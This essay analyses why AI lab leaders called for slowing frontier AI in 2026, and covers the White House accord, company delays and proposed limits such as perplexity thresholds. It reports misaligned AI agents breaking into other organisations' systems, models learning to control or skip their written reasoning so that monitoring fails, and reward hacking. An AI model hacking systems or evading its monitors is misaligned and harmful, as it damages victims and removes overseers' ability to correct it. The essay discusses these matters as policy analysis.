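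Even people who support pacing mean different things by it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, as comparing a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. On that reading, AI could keep improving at its current rate. Amodei wants models to improve more slowly than they do now, though he writes that progress "will still seem fast".

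### What changed their minds?

Amodei says two things convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he thought that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet by hijacking its computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

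His argument depends on both the break-in, which showed how such agents might behave, and the speed of progress, from which he judged how soon they could do serious harm. Companies could have fixed the fault before it mattered much if progress had been slow, and rapid progress would have been less alarming if the agents had behaved well.

Amodei also says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from the extra time. He now thinks an additional year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument for waiting until models are capable before slowing down, though it also suited Anthropic's interests, since the company was still trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023.

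Pachocki relied more on things that only OpenAI's staff could see. Internal results led him to expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. OpenAI was also losing confidence in its main way of watching its models, which is to read the reasoning they write down before they answer. He gives several causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning itself untouched by training.
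- They are better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.
- They can solve harder problems without writing down any reasoning at all.

Here, more capable models led directly to more caution, because the added ability made failures harder to notice. But Pachocki also used the models' power as a reason to continue. He thinks people will need strong AI to defend themselves against other AI. He sees the danger of a race and doesn't think speeding up research is the right choice for the field as a whole, but he believes OpenAI has to stay at the frontier and can do so only by automating its research.

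The Navier–Stokes proof probably had less influence on the leaders. Amodei doesn't include it in his two reasons, and it became public only four days before his essay. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. The proof may even have made a slowdown look less risky. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, treats it as the best evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of everyone else, including China.

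Coxon's resignation also probably came too late to have prompted a 3,800-word essay containing a new company commitment. It more likely helped the essay find an audience. The misuse reports and everyday experience that the Council on Foreign Relations lists alongside the break-in seem to have done the same, since that list is meant to explain a shift in public opinion. Amodei mentions cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but does not say they changed his mind. Slowing the next model would also do little to stop people from misusing the current one.

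The companies were probably worried about self-improving AI first, and the break-ins then made that worry urgent. Anthropic's June call came before the news of the break-ins. In September, unlike in June, Anthropic promised to do something on its own and its rivals agreed. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their models had broken into other organisations, so none of them could easily blame the problem on another company's carelessness.

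### Elections, investors and tougher rules

The leaders also had self-interested reasons to speak up. The midterm elections were 51 days away. According to Berkowitz, members of Congress were begging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

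This explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that asks for a slowdown while fighting audits may mainly want to choose its own rules. Amodei, by contrast, later proposed a law that would let regulators stop Anthropic from training a model. He may still have preferred this to the ban Sanders wanted, but he could have proposed a much weaker law.

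Critics could also point to Anthropic's share sale as a motive. Fudan University notes that the June report came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidential papers for a sale that would value it at almost $1 trillion. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the June call was genuine and said Amodei, he thought, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". By late September, the expected valuation had passed $2 trillion. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the leaked prospectus set out this expectation and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

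A warning like that can make a product sound powerful, but companies also warn investors about risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. Calling for slower progress would have been a risky way to raise the share price, since AI stocks fell after the September essays. The share sale also doesn't explain why Altman and Hassabis agreed, since Altman was postponing OpenAI's own sale and Google had been a public company for years.

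### "We can't pause"

The Trump administration had rejected a slowdown before Amodei asked for one. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause," arguing that China wouldn't and that if it pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters." Trump also refused after the essay came out.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied to the companies late on September 12. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said if they didn't, people would know the calls had been an election stunt or a bid for *regulatory capture* (getting a government to write or apply rules for their benefit). His challenge was a fair test of their sincerity, but a hard one to pass. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

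Martin calls this a kind of prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's complaint sounds more like the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In November it wrote that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that wouldn't change what either company did. If OpenAI meant what it wrote, evaluators who can report on both companies could change what they do.

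Berkowitz wrote the day after the essay appeared that no Chinese company had changed its mind in the same way. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while cooperating with it on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also welcomes the White House's moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

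Amodei accepts part of Bessent's argument. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that aren't slowing down will overtake them. If that lead is about six months, a six-week delay uses up about a quarter of it, and several such delays would use up the rest unless something also slowed the Chinese companies. This is why Amodei's plan for a slowdown includes export controls, even though on their own they look like a way to win a race.

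### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Nadella was among those who attended but didn't sign.

The Indian news agency IANS describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

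These controls are useful, and the part about hacking clearly responds to the summer's failures, but they don't limit how fast a company may improve its models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator it likes. The text allows for the steps to become law later. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

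Trump presented the accord as part of a competition. At the signing, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. The same day, he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

OpenAI was also showing new products that day, including a personal assistant that could act more independently. During Altman's presentation, Basu reports, the New York Times published an article about warnings from inside the company. OpenAI's executives had dismissed these warnings months before the first break-in. The company seems to have changed course only after a failure that outsiders could see.

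### What the companies gave up

Besides cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but doesn't say how long it lasted. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. Axios reported around September 8 that the Hugging Face break-in had led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development, so some of this restraint came before Amodei's essay.

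Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI thereby gave up a large and prestigious source of money. But by the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the postponement didn't leave it short of funds to compete.

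Anthropic's clearest sacrifice is delaying pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment first. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

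Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, so Anthropic's pause looks more like a response to what the next model might be able to do, while OpenAI's looks like a response to particular failures. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects are continuing at Anthropic during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the security work wasn't good enough by January.

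Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. In February, it had spent only 24 hours on checks before letting staff use the first Mythos model widely. The new wait doesn't apply to safety and security research, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

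Outsiders can't check most of this because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The delay is probably real, since the share-listing papers of October 26 already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have had legal consequences. But Anthropic had planned it at least five weeks before Amodei announced it, so it wasn't a new concession in late November.

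### What carried on

Anthropic kept releasing models on what looks like a normal schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. On November 19 the company sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. The delayed training run will affect products Anthropic would have sold in 2027, so it isn't yet clear how much the delay will cost the company.

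OpenAI continued to show what its models could do. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how the company posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model on October 6. The model may have done this work before the September pause, or the pause may have been short or partial, but OpenAI still published the results less than four weeks after Altman had agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development.

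The best independent evidence about the speed of AI development comes from METR, which Anthropic allowed to examine internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's November 5 finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research.

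Six weeks is a small part of that. Suppose a company makes no progress at all for six weeks of the year and works at double its old speed for the other 46. It still advances almost 1.8 times as far as it used to in a full year:

2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.77

Even at the low end of METR's range, the result is 1.15, so on these figures Anthropic would still be moving faster than it was in 2025. The delay does put it at a disadvantage to its rivals.

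Anthropic removed parts of METR's report before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details about what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His worry about an attention hazard was reasonable. But the removal also makes METR's conclusions hard to check, and rivals can already learn from the general finding that AI-assisted research works.

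Anthropic has publicly reported that safety work took up 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If the company has shifted its effort toward safety since then, a later measurement should be clearly higher. The number of staff it has moved to safety work is less informative unless we also know how many it employs on capabilities.

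### Two plans on one day

On November 30, a few hours apart, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a way to limit how fast AI improves. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally, or sell it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block both releases and internal use. Evaluators would work inside the companies.

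The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. That is about four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. Amodei puts a company's typical lead over its American rivals at only a few months, so a company that waited 90 days would lose most of that lead unless its rivals had to wait too.

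Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation for that last belief and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone, including China. Such a pause would remove his first objection, so he would have to rely on the other two.

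OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between companies. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. But the plan doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies stay within it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

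### How would anyone measure the limit?

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds largely on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Both fall as models improve.

Pachocki had proposed the measure on November 22 and published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as admitting that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI revealed its position to make a joint slowdown easier, which is an unusual purpose for a capability demonstration. This is close to the approach that Fudenberg and Koh's model supports, although OpenAI computed the figures with its own code and outsiders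 can't verify them.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing the loss for Anthropic's models too. He praised OpenAI's openness but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. It covers only pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks and can make it far more capable without changing its pre-training loss.

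OpenAI's own models show the problem. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the loss figures that Kaplan cited, together with scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

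A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable. It might also have missed years of progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pre-training figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

Kaplan also worried that companies might find ways to improve the number without making the model any safer, and that a limit on pre-training might push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task properly, so the limit could make the kind of behaviour behind the summer's break-ins more common.

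Kaplan's criticism is convincing if perplexity is used alone, but OpenAI had proposed using perplexity with other evaluations. Pachocki had also admitted that it doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between labs. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that even the two companies' published curves can only be compared by shape, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

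Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Biden's 2023 executive order, which used that number as its threshold, would have missed most of them.

Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a wait before a company uses a new model to build the next. This combination would be harder to cheat than a single number, but it would also be harder to agree on, and a company could dispute each result.

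### Do the leaders want protection?

Sacks and the Global Times both suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that protect their position. As in other industries, rules can favour the companies that can most easily afford to comply. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for audits, secure data centres and teams of lawyers, while a start-up may not be able to. A shared limit on progress could also keep the current leaders in front.

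Whether this happens depends on the rules. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models slows the leaders most and gives everyone else time to catch up. Compulsory testing for every developer would do more to keep newcomers out. Amodei's proposal has elements of both, and the export controls he proposes would clearly hold back Chinese competitors.

Other parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as self-protection. Companies that want regulation for their own convenience usually prefer a single weak national law that overrides stricter state laws. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also says a company that obeys them should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

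OpenAI lobbied against audits in the states, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted them as a barrier against smaller rivals. Its behaviour looks more like an attempt to avoid outside control than regulatory capture, and voluntary standards agreed between companies suit that aim well.

### Promises without enforcement

By early December, most of the limits on the companies' speed were self-imposed. Amodei's proposed law was still an outline, OpenAI's thresholds had no numbers, and each company could end its own delay at any time.

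Placing evaluators inside the companies was the part of the September plan that had progressed furthest. Anthropic had begun working with them, and OpenAI had promised to do the same. But Mowshowitz finds that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they want to protect their trade secrets. To tell whether a company had slowed down, an evaluator would need to know how fast it is improving its models and how it does so, which are among the secrets that matter most to a rival.
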